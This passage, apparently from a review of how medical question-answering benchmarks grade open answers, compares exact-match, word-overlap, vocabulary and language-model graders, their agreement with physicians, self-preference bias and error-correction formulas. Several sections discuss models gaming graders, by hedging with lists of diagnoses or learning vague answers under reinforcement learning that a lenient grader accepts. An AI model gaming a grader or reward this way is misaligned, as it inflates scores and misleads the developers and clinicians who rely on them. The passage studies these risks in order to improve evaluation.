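Both sets of rules reject "an abnormal heart rhythm" as too broad. In a worked example, Philipp and colleagues ask which vitamin matters for blood clotting. They accept "phylloquinone", a chemical name for vitamin K, and reject "fat-soluble vitamins". Without such a rule, "heart disease" would be accepted for almost any heart question. But the rule makes the verdict depend on which phrase the examiners chose. If the reference had been "atrial fibrillation", a model that wrote the broader term "supraventricular tachycardia" would get no credit.

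The answer "tachycardia-induced cardiomyopathy" names the condition when the question asked for its cause, though the term means heart muscle disease caused by a fast rhythm. A strict grader could reject it for leaving out "supraventricular". Accepting it seems fairer, because it links the fast rhythm to the weak heart, and the tracing already shows the kind of rhythm. "Dilated cardiomyopathy" should fail, because it only restates what the heart scan found.

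A model might also hedge by listing several things that can weaken a heart, such as "atrial fibrillation, alcohol or a viral infection". Chandak and colleagues' prompt allows additional correct answers, and they acknowledge that they did not test whether models could exploit this by listing many. The simplest remedy is to ask for one answer and mark only that. Chandak and colleagues did something similar with models that reason at length, requiring them to put the final answer between markers so that the grader read only that part.

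Finally, a model might write "chronic supraventricular tachycardia, so start verapamil". Verapamil slows the heart but weakens its contractions, so doctors avoid it in patients like this one. Chandak and colleagues tell the grader to check only whether the answer matches the reference, so this answer passes. Philipp and colleagues tell graders to reject any answer that contains a potentially dangerous statement. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a benchmark of real patients' questions, a reply scores zero if it contains an error that could harm the patient and never gets full marks if it adds a false statement.

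| Written answer | How it differs from the reference | Rules of Chandak and colleagues | Rules of Philipp and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic SVT | Abbreviation | Match | Correct |
| Atrial fibrillation | Narrower | Match, if the grader counts it as a supraventricular tachycardia | Correct |
| An abnormal heart rhythm | Broader | No match | Incorrect |
| Tachycardia-induced cardiomyopathy | Names the condition, with its cause | Probably no match | Unclear |
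| Atrial fibrillation, alcohol or a viral infection | Several answers | Unclear | Probably incorrect |
| Chronic supraventricular tachycardia, so start verapamil | Dangerous addition | Match | Incorrect |

Asking for a short phrase with no explanation removes most dangerous additions to the answer, but it also prevents the benchmark from detecting a model that would have recommended verapamil in an explanation.

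### String rules and medical vocabularies

The grader that needs the least compute is an exact-match program, which converts both texts to lower case, strips the punctuation and checks whether they are identical. Chen and colleagues tested a looser version that searches the response for the reference phrase. Both programs take almost no compute and always give the same verdict on the same text. On the heart question, the phrase search would reject "chronic SVT" and "atrial fibrillation", and accept "this is not chronic supraventricular tachycardia".

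Chen and colleagues needed a grader in both stages of training their medical model, first to select written reasoning for the model to imitate and then to reward its correct answers. They checked 200 gradings by hand and found that exact match was right 70.5% of the time in the first stage and 74.5% in the second.

Word-overlap measures give partial credit for shared words. The best known, BLEU and ROUGE, come from research on translation and summaries. A simple version calculates the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference and the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer, then averages the two. "Chronic ventricular tachycardia" shares two of its three words with the reference and scores 0.67, although it is a different and usually more dangerous rhythm. "Atrial fibrillation" shares none and scores zero, so any pass mark low enough to accept it would also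 accept "chronic ventricular tachycardia".

Embedding measures are meant to compare meaning. A model turns each phrase into a list of numbers, and a program calculates how closely the two lists point in the same direction. This can match synonyms that share no words, but it handles numbers badly. Liu and Kolachalama (2026), in *Entity-centric evaluation of large language model responses for medical question-answering tasks*, found that "39.1°C" and "90°C" were similar enough to pass their threshold, so they also required the two phrases to share at least 30% of their words. That rule would make sense for checking whether an explanation mentioned the findings in the case, as they were doing, but in answer matching it would again reject "SVT".

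A program can also compare the two answers using a medical vocabulary, which gives each concept a code and lists its synonyms. It finds the medical terms in the written answer, looks up their codes and compares them with the reference's code. This works well for drugs, since a brand name and a generic name lead to the same substance. For diagnoses, the result depends on how the vocabulary groups diseases. In ICD-10, the World Health Organization's list of diagnosis codes, supraventricular tachycardia is in group I47 and atrial fibrillation is in group I48. If the reference is supraventricular tachycardia, a grader that compares these codes would mark atrial fibrillation wrong because of a grouping designed for health statistics. Someone also has to build and maintain the software that finds the terms, and it can miss unusual phrasing or a "not".

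### A language model with the reference

Developers can instead give a language model the reference and the answer and ask whether they match. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o this way, and it was right on 96.5% of the hand-checked gradings in the first stage and 94.5% in the second. They also trained a much smaller model on 20,000 graded examples, and it was right more than 90% of the time.

Their prompt shows the grader only the response and the reference. If the response is just "atrial fibrillation", the grader must judge it without the heart tracing, the best evidence for accepting it. A wrong rejection is also particularly harmful in the first stage of this training, because after each rejection the program prompts the model to agree that its conclusion is false and look for another. A model that had correctly diagnosed atrial fibrillation would then write reasons against it, and that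 text could become training material if the grader accepted a later answer.

Chandak and colleagues also show the grader the question. They compared graders with human judgements on MMLU-Pro and on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Their larger graders agreed with a person about as often as two people agreed with each other, and the small Qwen3-4B came close. The grader added little to the cost, and across 17 models, open questions with a grader cost no more in total than multiple choice, because models write longer responses when they have options. A model given options often works out its own answer first, fails to find it on the list, and then starts again or goes through the options one by one.

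These results come from favourable conditions. Two of the researchers did the human marking, with help from web searches, and kept only questions that both judged to be specific enough and to have only one right answer. Few of the remaining 493 MMLU-Pro and 126 GPQA Diamond questions were likely to need the kind of judgement that the heart question does.

Philipp and colleagues tested graders on medical questions against the judgments of ten physicians. They took 3,800 German flashcard questions, each a sentence with one gap, and collected answers from five models. They picked 80% of the questions from those where no model had reproduced the reference word for word. Nine language models then graded the answers, using the reference as guidance. All ten physicians marked the answers to 200 of the questions.

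On those 200 questions, the best grader, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the physicians' majority verdict on 87.8% of answers, about as often as an average physician agreed with the majority of the other nine (88.3%). Qwen3-4B, which had done well in Chandak and colleagues' study, agreed on 78.8%, and Gemma 3 4B on 69.2%. The small models may have struggled with German, medicine or the harder sample. They also had to judge whether each answer was medically accurate and complete, which takes more knowledge than comparing two phrases.

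**Lenient and strict graders.** Overall agreement does not show which kind of error a grader makes. In the Polish study, Lasik and colleagues report a kappa of 0.649 between their grader, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and medical experts. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Correcting for chance matters because the experts rejected 523 of the 743 answers, so a grader that rejected everything would have agreed with them 70% of the time, but its kappa would be zero.

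The grader accepted 270 answers and the experts 220, so the agreement expected by chance (*p*ₑ) is about 0.56 and the observed agreement (*p*ₒ) is about 0.84. The grader and the experts therefore disagreed on about 116 answers. Since the grader accepted 50 more than the experts did, it must have accepted about 83 that they rejected and rejected about 33 that they accepted. The experts accepted only about 69% of the answers the grader accepted.

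Lasik and colleagues found that the grader relied too much on words the answer shared with the reference and often missed errors elsewhere in the answer. In the disagreements that a senior physician reviewed, some answers added unnecessary material that contained a mistake, and others invented, misused or misspelled medical terms. The experts were more likely than the grader to count these as errors.

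Graders can also be too strict. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), which uses questions about medical images, reports that experts confirmed 90.6% of the answers its grader accepted. However, the grader accepted only 75.3% of the valid answers. Both figures come from a hard sample of 125 answers, which included all 55 on which the candidate graders had disagreed. The researchers preferred a strict grader because accepting wrong answers inflates a model's score, while rejecting valid paraphrases only understates it. That is reasonable when scoring a single model, but it may skew comparisons if one model paraphrases more than another.

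In the German study, four of five graders scored their own model's answers 8 to 16 percentage points higher than graders from other model families did. Chandak and colleagues saw no such preference. The difference may come from the grading task. A model that has learned a false medical claim will probably repeat it in an answer and then approve it when grading, but this matters less if the grader only compares the answer with a reference.

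### Sending unclear answers to a second grader

Language models seldom flag doubtful answers when grading, so a developer who wants a person to check those answers needs another way to find them. The German physicians could decline to mark an answer if they lacked the expertise. The median physician declined 2.7% of the time on the easiest questions and 13.7% on the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, the two best graders, never declined.

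Cocchieri and colleagues used the original answer options for this in the ReMedQA experiments.

1. Qwen3-32B reads the written answer and the four options, and either picks the option or options that the answer corresponds to or reports "no clear match".
2. If it picks one option, a program compares that option with the key. If it picks several, the answer counts as wrong.
3. If it finds no clear match, a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judges whether the answer is valid anyway. GPT-5-mini does this when Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the answer.

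The second grader handled at most 10% of the answers on each benchmark. When the researchers checked 300 of the first grader's matches, they agreed with 95.5%. A medical expert with over 15 years of experience reviewed 200 of the second grader's verdicts and found about 81% fully correct, 7% partly acceptable and the rest factually wrong. If the second grader handles 10% of the answers, the whole procedure is right about 94% of the time (0.9 × 95.5% + 0.1 × 81%).

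The second grader's lower accuracy is unsurprising because the first grader has already removed the easy answers. The remaining answers are those where open questions are supposed to improve on multiple choice, such as a valid diagnosis that the examiners didn't list.

*ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also matched written diagnoses to the original options, but did not tell the grader which option was correct, so the grader could not stretch an answer to fit it. A vague answer could still be matched to the correct option because the grader saw the list, which could also have happened in the ReMedQA experiments.

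Two resident physicians checked 70 of these gradings by GPT-5-mini without knowing its verdicts. They agreed with the grader in 80.7% of their ratings and with each other on 84.6% of the answers. The grader rarely missed a valid match, but the physicians confirmed only 68.7% of the matches it had accepted. That is almost the same as the figure derived from the Polish study, but it is based on only 35 accepted answers and could easily be off by 15 points.

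### Human markers

The NBME's markers did much better than any of these graders. The three physicians who had rejected the ambiguous questions wrote marking rules for the rest. Two nurse practitioners and two physician assistants then marked every answer independently, and the physicians decided the verdict unless all four agreed.

Any two markers agreed on 98% of all responses. Many students gave the same answer, so Mee and colleagues also counted each distinct response once. Counted that way, two markers agreed on 95% of responses, and all four agreed on 90%. Students got about 65% of these questions right, so two markers would agree about 55% of the time by chance, and 98% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.96.

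The ten German physicians agreed with each other on only 84.1% of answers, with a kappa of 0.61. They were more highly qualified than the NBME's markers, so a lack of expertise cannot explain the lower agreement. The German sample was harder, and Philipp and colleagues had not removed ambiguous questions in the same way. But the NBME's markers also had rules for each question, written by people who had seen students' answers, while the German physicians had general rules and worked without discussion. A rule written for the heart question settles whether atrial fibrillation counts, which general rules leave each marker to decide.

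Mee and colleagues cite later work in which Suen and colleagues trained an automatic system on a modest number of human-marked student answers from the experiment. Its marks matched the human marks on 98% of responses.

Marking answers by hand is slow. Chandak and colleagues needed about a minute to mark each answer on MMLU-Pro. At that rate, one person would need about 615 hours to mark twelve models' answers to the 3,076 questions that Nananukul and Kejriwal used. Marking only the tenth of the answers that an initial grader finds unclear would take about 62 hours. People would save more time by marking each distinct answer once and reusing the verdict.

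### Why the accuracy figures differ

| Grader | Answers checked | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match (Chen and colleagues) | 200 gradings from training | 70.5% and 74.5% in the two stages |
| GPT-4o with the reference (Chen and colleagues) | 200 gradings from training | 96.5% and 94.5% in the two stages |
| Qwen3-32B, matching answers to options (Cocchieri and colleagues) | 300 | 95.5% |
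| Gemini 2.5 Flash, on answers without a clear match (Cocchieri and colleagues) | 200 | About 81% fully correct |
| Gemini 3 Flash with the reference (Philipp and colleagues) | Answers to 200 questions | 87.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro with the reference (Lasik and colleagues) | 743 | About 84% |
| GPT-5-mini, matching answers to options without the key (Fang and colleagues) | 70 | 80.7% |
| One human marker against another (Mee and colleagues) | All answers to 71 questions | 98%, or 95% of distinct answers |

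Much of the spread in grader accuracy probably reflects the share of easy answers in each sample. In the first stage of Chen and colleagues' check, exact match was wrong on 29.5% of the gradings and GPT-4o on 3.5%. GPT-4o was therefore right on at least 26 of every 29.5 gradings that exact match got wrong, or 88%, even if all of its own errors were among them. The same calculation gives at least 78% for the second stage. These minimums are close to the 81% to 88% that other graders reached on harder samples. A developer who reports 96% accuracy may therefore have a grader no better than one that scored 85% elsewhere.

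None of these checks used the strongest models of late 2026, which may well grade better. Better medical knowledge would help them notice false additions, but it wouldn't help them determine whether the examiners meant to accept a narrower answer, because that is a decision about the test.

Agreement between two machine graders is weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement between a machine grader and people. *EarlyDx* (2026), a benchmark of diagnoses from emergency visits, uses a machine grader to count how many of a model's listed diagnoses match the recorded ones. A second machine grader gave the same count in 89.7% of cases, and a manual review agreed with the first grader's count in 94 of 100. The manual review could catch a mistake that both graders make, such as treating "supraventricular tachycardia" as a category that excludes atrial fibrillation.

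### What a benchmark should publish about its grader

A reader cannot interpret an open-question score without knowing how the developers graded it. They should publish at least four things.

The grading prompt determines whether the grader is given the question and the options, whether answers narrower than the reference pass, and how to mark a response that gives several answers or adds a false claim. Two developers who use the same grader model with different prompts could give the answer "atrial fibrillation" opposite marks.

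A grader's decisions can change with its model version and settings. Philipp and colleagues requested Gemini 3 Flash through a general name for Google's latest Flash model, which could later point to a different model, so they also recorded the exact version and the date of the run. Chandak and colleagues suggest that everyone use the same grader with downloadable weights, because a company can withdraw a commercial model. They also set the randomness in the grader's output to the minimum. *EarlyDx* used one fixed grader and stored its decisions, so others can reproduce the scores without running the grader again.

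Developers should have people check a sample of the grader's decisions, and should say who checked them and how the answers were chosen. They should report the numbers of wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately for each model tested, because a grader may be harsher on one model's style than on another's. Philipp and colleagues recommend physician-marked samples for this and, where possible, a grader from a different family than the models under test.

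**The accepted and rejected answers for each question.** For the heart question, the entry might look like this.

| Rule | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reference | Chronic supraventricular tachycardia |
| Also accept | Chronic SVT; atrial fibrillation; tachycardia-induced cardiomyopathy |
| Reject | Abnormal heart rhythm; dilated cardiomyopathy; ventricular tachycardia |
| Several answers | Reject unless every one is on the accepted list |
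| Added treatment advice | Reject if it could harm this patient |

No list will be complete, because a later model may give an answer nobody expected. The developers can then rule on it, add it to the list and re-mark the earlier models' stored answers, so that the same rules apply to every model.

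## How grading errors distort scores

Even a grader with published rules and a hand-checked sample rejects some correct answers and accepts some wrong ones. These errors partly cancel, so a score can look reasonable even when there are many of both.

### From true accuracy to reported score

Let *p* be a model's true accuracy, *s* the share of its right answers that the grader accepts, and *c* the share of its wrong answers that the grader rejects. For a diagnostic test, doctors call *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity. The reported score *q* is then

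*q* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)

If *s* is 0.95 and *c* is 0.90, this becomes *q* = 0.10 + 0.85*p*. A model that is always wrong would score 10% and a perfect one 95%, so scores span a narrower range than the true accuracies. Models with a true accuracy above about 67% score too low, and models below it score too high. A true gap of 4 points between two models shrinks to 3.4.

A model that is truly 95% accurate scores 90.75%. On 2,000 questions, it would give 1,900 right answers, of which the grader would reject 95, and 100 wrong answers, of which the grader would reject 90. A developer who read the 185 rejected answers to find the model's weaknesses would therefore find that about half were correct.

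Solving the formula for *p* gives a correction:

*p* = (*q* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The correction turns 90.75% back into 95%, but only if *s* and *c* are known. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that it becomes unstable when the grader is weak, because the denominator is then small. The counts from the Polish study imply an *s* of about 0.85 and a *c* of about 0.84, which gives a denominator of 0.69. A one-point error in the reported score therefore becomes 1.4 points after correction. With a denominator of 0.3, it would become 3.3 points.

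### Errors that differ between models

If *s* and *c* are the same for every model, the scores still rank the models correctly. If they differ, the ranking can reverse.

Suppose model A answers 92% of questions correctly and model B answers 90% correctly. B tends to use the same terms as the reference answers, and the grader accepts 97% of its correct answers. A tends to use more specific terms, such as "atrial fibrillation" where the reference is "chronic supraventricular tachycardia", and the grader accepts only 92% of its correct answers. The grader also accepts 10% of each model's wrong answers. A then scores 85.4% and B scores 88.3%, so the worse model leads by almost 3 points.

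A one-point change in *s*, the share of right answers the grader accepts, moves the score by *p* points, where *p* is the model's true accuracy. A one-point change in *c*, the share of wrong answers it accepts, moves the score by 1 − *p* points. For strong models, *s* therefore matters far more than *c*. A's true lead of 2 points over B would disappear if *s* were about 2 points lower for A than for B. For a model that is right 30% of the time, *c* matters more than twice as much as *s*, so a lenient grader mainly inflates weak models' scores.

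*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out that a developer can reuse one estimate of *s* and *c* for several models only if the grader errs equally on each. It also describes a method that avoids this assumption. People mark a sample of one model's answers by hand, and the developer calculates

accuracy = hand-marked score on the sample + λ × (grader's score on the whole test − grader's score on the sample)

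where λ is a weight chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. For example, people might accept 94% of the sample, while the grader accepts 89% of the sample and 91% of the whole test. The sample was apparently a little harder than the rest, and with λ = 1 the estimate is 96%. The drawback is that each model needs its own hand-marked sample.

### What a check of 200 answers can settle

Developers often check a grader on about 200 answers. With a sample of that size, an observed agreement rate of 96.5%, the best figure Chen and colleagues report for GPT-4o, is consistent with a true rate of about 93% to 98%. The correction formula also needs *s* and *c* separately, so a single agreement rate isn't enough.

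Suppose people check 200 random answers from a model that is right 95% of the time, so about 190 are right and 10 are wrong. If the grader accepts 95% of the right ones, the true *s* could be anywhere from about 91% to 97%. If it rejects nine of the ten wrong ones, the true *c* could be anywhere from 60% to 98%. Because of the uncertainty in *s* alone, a reported score of 90.75% could correspond to a true accuracy anywhere from 92% to almost 100%, a range wider than the gap between most leading models. Checking 2,000 answers would narrow that range to about one point either way.

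*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval for the corrected score and shows how to divide human checking between right and wrong answers to narrow that interval. For a strong model, most of the checking should go to right answers, because wrongly rejecting them distorts the score most. The "true" accuracy is still accuracy according to the people who did the checking, and physicians disagree with each other.

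### The same answers under different graders

Ren and colleagues had two OpenAI models grade the same 500 answers that a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave on HealthBench, a set of health conversations in which each answer gains or loses points on criteria that clinicians wrote. The answers scored 24.7% with GPT-4.1, the official grader, and 42.0% with GPT-4.1-mini. Scores varied by only about 1.6 points between repeated runs, so the difference came from the graders.

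In one example, a user asks about taking massive doses of vitamins for hair regrowth. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini disagreed on four grading criteria worth 26 of the 75 possible points. One criterion rewards an answer that clarifies which vitamins the user means. GPT-4.1-mini awarded the points because the answer listed some vitamins, while GPT-4.1 withheld the points because the answer contained no clarifying question. Another criterion deducts nine points for failing to ask for clarification. GPT-4.1-mini wrote that the answer contained no such question but mistakenly recorded that the criterion did not apply.

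A good grader for one task may be a poor one for another. Warner and colleagues had about ten candidate graders score the same answers, then asked people to compare the graders blind on the questions where they disagreed most. Gemini 3 Flash did well at most kinds of marking but was far too lenient with numerical scores, so the researchers used Grok 4.1 Fast for those. On one benchmark, people preferred GPT-5 nano, one of the smallest candidates. Warner and colleagues also found that some new models know enough medicine to correct a poor reference answer. This makes the verdict more accurate, but a newer grader may then be using a different answer key.

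**Preference for a model's own answers.** Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions that American physicians had asked at work. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, without seeing which model wrote them. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven did on average, and the mean gap was 1.22 places.

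The models' preference for their own answers ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Based on the published figures, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other models ranked them at about 4.7. A developer who used GPT-5.6 Sol as the only grader would therefore conclude that it was one of the best of the eight models, although the others ranked it in the middle.

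Obvious remedies did little to reduce the preference. It averaged 1.26 places without a list of criteria, and it fell by only 0.09 when the researchers revealed who had written each answer. Ansari and colleagues suggest that models respond to a familiar style or way of reasoning. Answers that were twice as long also ranked about 1.3 places higher. Because physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, the experiment shows that the graders disagree consistently, but not which of them is right.

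Graders' preference for their own answers seems to extend to answers from related models. In Ansari and colleagues' experiment, two models from the same company ranked that company's answers 1.27 places higher than outside models did, though this figure includes each model's preference for itself. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) separated the two effects on general tasks by never letting a grader judge its own text. Across four families of open models from 2024, graders from the same family preferred that family's answers more often than other graders did, by an average of 6.7 points, ranging from 3.4 for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. Changing the mix of graders changed the winner in 18.5% of the pairwise comparisons.

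Graders' preference for answers from their own model family appears to be partly due to familiarity. Awuni and colleagues found that graders assigned about twice as much probability to each token of text from their own family as to each token from other families. Adjusting for the probability a grader assigned to each answer reduced the measured family preference by 61%.

Studies do not consistently find that models favor their own or their family's output. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports that GPT and Claude graders scored their own families higher, while Llama and Mistral graders did not. In *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Prem, Kuppa and colleagues (2026) had six models judge the validity of exam questions that the same six models had written. Models favored their own questions by 0 to 11 points, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

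In most of these experiments, the graders had no reference answer. Their preferences should be weaker when they have one, though the German study still found some. In the formula, such a preference gives one competitor a higher *s* or a lower *c*, which can reverse the ranking.

### When the grader becomes a training reward

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to give the kinds of answers that earned high rewards. If the reward is a grader's verdict, training raises the reported score *q*, but it raises the true accuracy *p* only to the extent that the two are linked.

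Random grading errors mostly slow learning. Systematic errors are worse, because the model can learn to give answers that trigger them. Suppose a model's best guess at a diagnosis is right 20% of the time. With *s* at 0.95 and *c* at 0.90, the grader accepts that guess 27% of the time. If the grader accepts a vague answer, or one that lists three diseases, half the time, training will favour that answer over the best guess.

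This lowers *c*, because more of the model's wrong answers become the kind that the grader accepts. A model that is right 60% of the time and scores 61% would score 73% if training reduced *c* from 0.90 to 0.60 and changed nothing else. A check of the grader on answers from before training would miss this, so developers need to repeat it on the trained model's answers.

Wrongly rejecting correct answers during training can also make a model less specific. A model that repeatedly loses the reward for "atrial fibrillation" may learn to write "supraventricular tachycardia", which matches the reference but gives a doctor less information.

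Rewards for multiple-choice answers have loopholes too. Warner and colleagues expect reinforcement learning to expose more faults in their marking program, which already marks a correct answer as wrong if it appears only in the middle of a paragraph. A programmer can fix such a fault with a rule, but confirming that a language model grader has stopped accepting vague answers is harder.

### What HuatuoGPT-o1 gained

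HuatuoGPT-o1 is the model that Chen and colleagues trained on their 40,000 converted questions. They used half of the questions to produce written reasoning for the model to imitate, and the other half for reinforcement learning with GPT-4o as the grader. The reward was

- 1 if GPT-4o accepted the answer
- 0.1 if GPT-4o rejected it
- 0 if the model did not write out its thinking before answering

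The training also penalised the model for drifting too far from its starting point. Under these rules, a wrong answer with written thinking gets a higher reward than a right answer without it, so the reward encourages written thinking as well as correctness.

The smaller version started from Llama 3.1 8B. Its scores rose on all three of the usual benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 8B | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
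|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 58.7% | 69.0% | 72.6% |
| MedMCQA | 56.0% | 57.9% | 60.4% |
| PubMedQA | 75.2% | 77.7% | 79.2% |

Imitation produced about 10 of the 14 points gained on MedQA, and the graded rewards produced the other 4. A Chinese version of the model showed a similar pattern, rising from 71.4% to 79.8% on the Chinese part of MedQA.

These tests show that training mainly on open questions can improve a model's choice among listed options. Because they were all multiple-choice, they don't measure how much the model improved at answering without options. The training data also included 4,000 questions with their options left in, which may have helped on the tests.

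Chen and colleagues also trained the same starting model on the original multiple-choice questions, and it scored only 60.0% on MedQA. They conclude that training on multiple choice alone is ineffective. However, that model learned to output only the correct option, while HuatuoGPT-o1 learned from long written reasoning, so the two differed in reasoning text as well as question format. Another of their experiments partly separates these effects. A model trained on the converted questions with short written responses and no reasoning scored 65.2%, so the reasoning accounts for about 4 of the 9 points between 60.0% and 69.0%. The other 5 could come from the open format or the written responses.

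AlphaMed is a useful comparison because its developers trained it with reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions, using a simple rule to mark the chosen option and no written reasoning to imitate. Ren and colleagues found little difference between AlphaMed and HuatuoGPT-o1 when both were built on Llama 3.1 8B. HuatuoGPT-o1 scored higher on the five-option version of MedQA (72.3% to 70.5%), but AlphaMed had the higher average over eight benchmarks (59.0% to 57.8%).

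This suggests that rewarding the correct option can work about as well as rewarding open answers through a grader, at least when the tests also have options. Such tests may favour AlphaMed, which was trained on that format. Nobody seems to have trained two copies of one model with the same questions, reasoning text and reward, changing only whether the options were visible, and then tested both on open questions.

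### The case for keeping the options

Because of their HealthBench experiment, Ren and colleagues returned to answer options when they built their own benchmark, MR-Bench. They argue that options give an "objective and reproducible evaluation signal" and can still require reasoning if the distractors are good enough.

MR-Bench uses 1,000 hospital admissions from MIMIC-IV, a database of anonymised patient records, with equal numbers from four time periods. In one task, the model is given a patient's diagnoses, procedures, history and part of the prescription list, and must pick the missing drugs from eight options. Many of the wrong options are drugs known to interact dangerously with the correct one, so a model that ignores drug interactions is likely to answer incorrectly. In the other task, the model picks the procedures the patient had, and the wrong options are other patients' procedures.

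GPT-5 scored highest on MR-Bench, averaging 64.1% on its two tasks, so the benchmark is far from saturated. It also reveals weaknesses that examination questions miss. On MedQA, Google's medically trained MedGemma 4B scored 13.5 points higher than the general model it was built from, but on MR-Bench it scored 10.2 points lower. These results are good evidence that MedQA is saturated because of its questions, not its multiple-choice format.

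HuatuoGPT-o1's results also look more modest on the same benchmark, MR-Bench. The version built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 37.3%, compared with 28.5% for the original model. A version built on Qwen2.5-7B, a stronger starting model, gained less than a point.

Other researchers have tried to repair the multiple-choice format. Ren and colleagues note that JMED, a Chinese benchmark, uses longer lists of options to reduce guessing and shortcuts. Warner and colleagues found that adding one more wrong option to the MedBullets questions and shuffling the order could lower scores considerably, especially for small models. A model that knows the answer should not be affected by another wrong option, so the drop shows which models were unsure.

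Prem and colleagues address the worry that models have memorised the questions. Six models wrote new five-option questions and voted on whether each was valid, until each model had 50 accepted questions. A search of more than 200,000 public questions and documents found no copies. Five physicians answered 90 of the questions and got 85.6% right. They flagged 17 as possibly faulty, but another physician upheld the original answer in every case. Developers can repeat the process whenever the old questions leak into training data.

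These repairs have weaknesses. The answer key in MR-Bench records what the hospital did, which was not always the best or only reasonable treatment, so a procedure given to another patient might also have been defensible. Language models still influence Prem and colleagues' scores by deciding which questions to keep. The six models averaged about 88% on the whole test but 98.3% on the 79 questions that all six had given the top rating for medical accuracy. Four of the six were significantly more likely to give the top rating to questions they answered correctly. A strict panel like this may therefore discard sound questions because they are hard.

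The test also barely separated the models, which scored between 85.7% and 91.7%. With 300 questions, it could reliably detect only gaps of about 9 points or more.

Unstable grading is also a weaker objection to short checkable answers than to HealthBench, because deciding whether an answer "clarifies" something leaves much more room for interpretation than deciding whether "podagra" means gout. A well-written open question with a list of accepted answers should provide most, though not all, of the stability that Ren and colleagues wanted.

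### Exact marks with options or imperfect marks without

The formula for grading errors also describes cueing, so we can compare the two kinds of error directly. Suppose we count a model as right only if it could have written the answer itself. Answer options then act like a grader that accepts every right answer and some wrong ones. Students who could not write an answer chose the right option about 43% of the time, which corresponds to *s* = 1 and *c* = 0.57. This leaves out negative cueing, and the rate for models is uncertain.

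Under these assumptions, a model that could write 60% of the answers would score 77% with options and 61% when a grader with *s* at 0.95 and *c* at 0.90 marks its written answers. A model that could write 95% would score 97% with options and 91% from the grader. Cueing therefore distorts the scores of middling models more than those of strong ones, while grading errors do the reverse.

Both kinds of error also make it harder to tell two models apart. The table gives the number of questions needed to detect a true gap of 4 points, as a multiple of the number needed with perfect marking. These figures hold if the two models' answers are independent and the errors affect both models equally.

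| Method | Models at 95% and 91% | Models at 60% and 56% |
|---|---|---|
| Options, with 43% of unknown answers chosen correctly | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Good grader (*s* = 0.95, *c* = 0.90) | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Weaker grader (*s* = 0.85, *c* = 0.84) | 5.2 | 2.1 |

For strong models, multiple-choice questions do slightly better than open questions with a good grader and much better than open questions with a weak one. For middling models, open questions with a good grader are clearly better. The results would shift towards open questions if models gain more from options than students do, and away from them if models gain less.

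Grading error is the more serious problem when small differences between strong models matter, or when people compare scores from different laboratories or years. Multiple-choice scores don't depend on which grader model is available at the time. Grading error is also worse when the grader belongs to the same model family as one of the models being compared.

Cueing is a more serious problem than grading error when someone wants to know how a model will perform without a list of options. A hospital that sees a score of 77% may expect the model to name the right diagnosis for about three in four patients, when it would do so for three in five. Developers can correct a score for grading errors by hand-marking a larger sample to estimate how far off the grader is. But they can't tell from the chosen letters alone which answers the model could have written without the list.

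## What a single checkable answer leaves out

Suppose the man with the painful toe has not yet seen a doctor and asks a chatbot for advice at night. "Gout" may well be the right diagnosis, but he also needs to know whether he can wait until morning to see a doctor and which painkiller is safe for him. Much of a doctor's work consists of such decisions, and most of them have several good answers.

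A doctor would first ask him questions, and could reasonably start with fever, earlier attacks or kidney disease. The doctor would then judge the urgency, because an infected joint needs hospital care the same day and nobody can rule out infection from a description. If it is gout, the man can take an anti-inflammatory drug, colchicine or a steroid, depending on his other illnesses and which side effects he minds most. The doctor also needs to explain this in a way he can follow and tell him what remains uncertain until someone examines the joint. Staged cases can test some of these decisions, but only by fixing in advance what happens at each step.

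### Sure grading and wide coverage

Questions that cover more of this work have more good answers, and graders can be less sure of the mark. Grading is hardest without a reference answer or a list of criteria. In *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?*, Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested programs that split a medical text into separate claims, search the literature for evidence on each and use a language model to compare the claim with the evidence. On SciFact, a set of short claims that experts wrote from research papers, the best combination caught 81% of the false claims. On 540 long answers about mental health and pregnancy, the same combination caught 17% of the errors that clinicians had marked.

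| What the model writes | What the question can cover | How sure the grading is |
|---|---|---|
| A letter | Choosing among listed answers | Software gives the same mark every time |
| A short answer, marked by detailed rules | Naming one diagnosis, test or drug | Two NBME markers agreed on 98% of responses |
| A long reply, marked against criteria | Advice, explanation, follow-up questions, safety | Two physicians agreed on about 78% of HealthBench marks |
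| A long reply, checked against the literature | The truth of each claim, whatever the subject | The best program caught 17% of the errors |

### How HealthBench adds up points

Rubric grading, the third row of the table, replaces the single reference answer with a list of weighted criteria. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the best-known benchmark of this kind. It has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria, written by 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. The median conversation has 11 criteria, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese successor. The grading has four steps.

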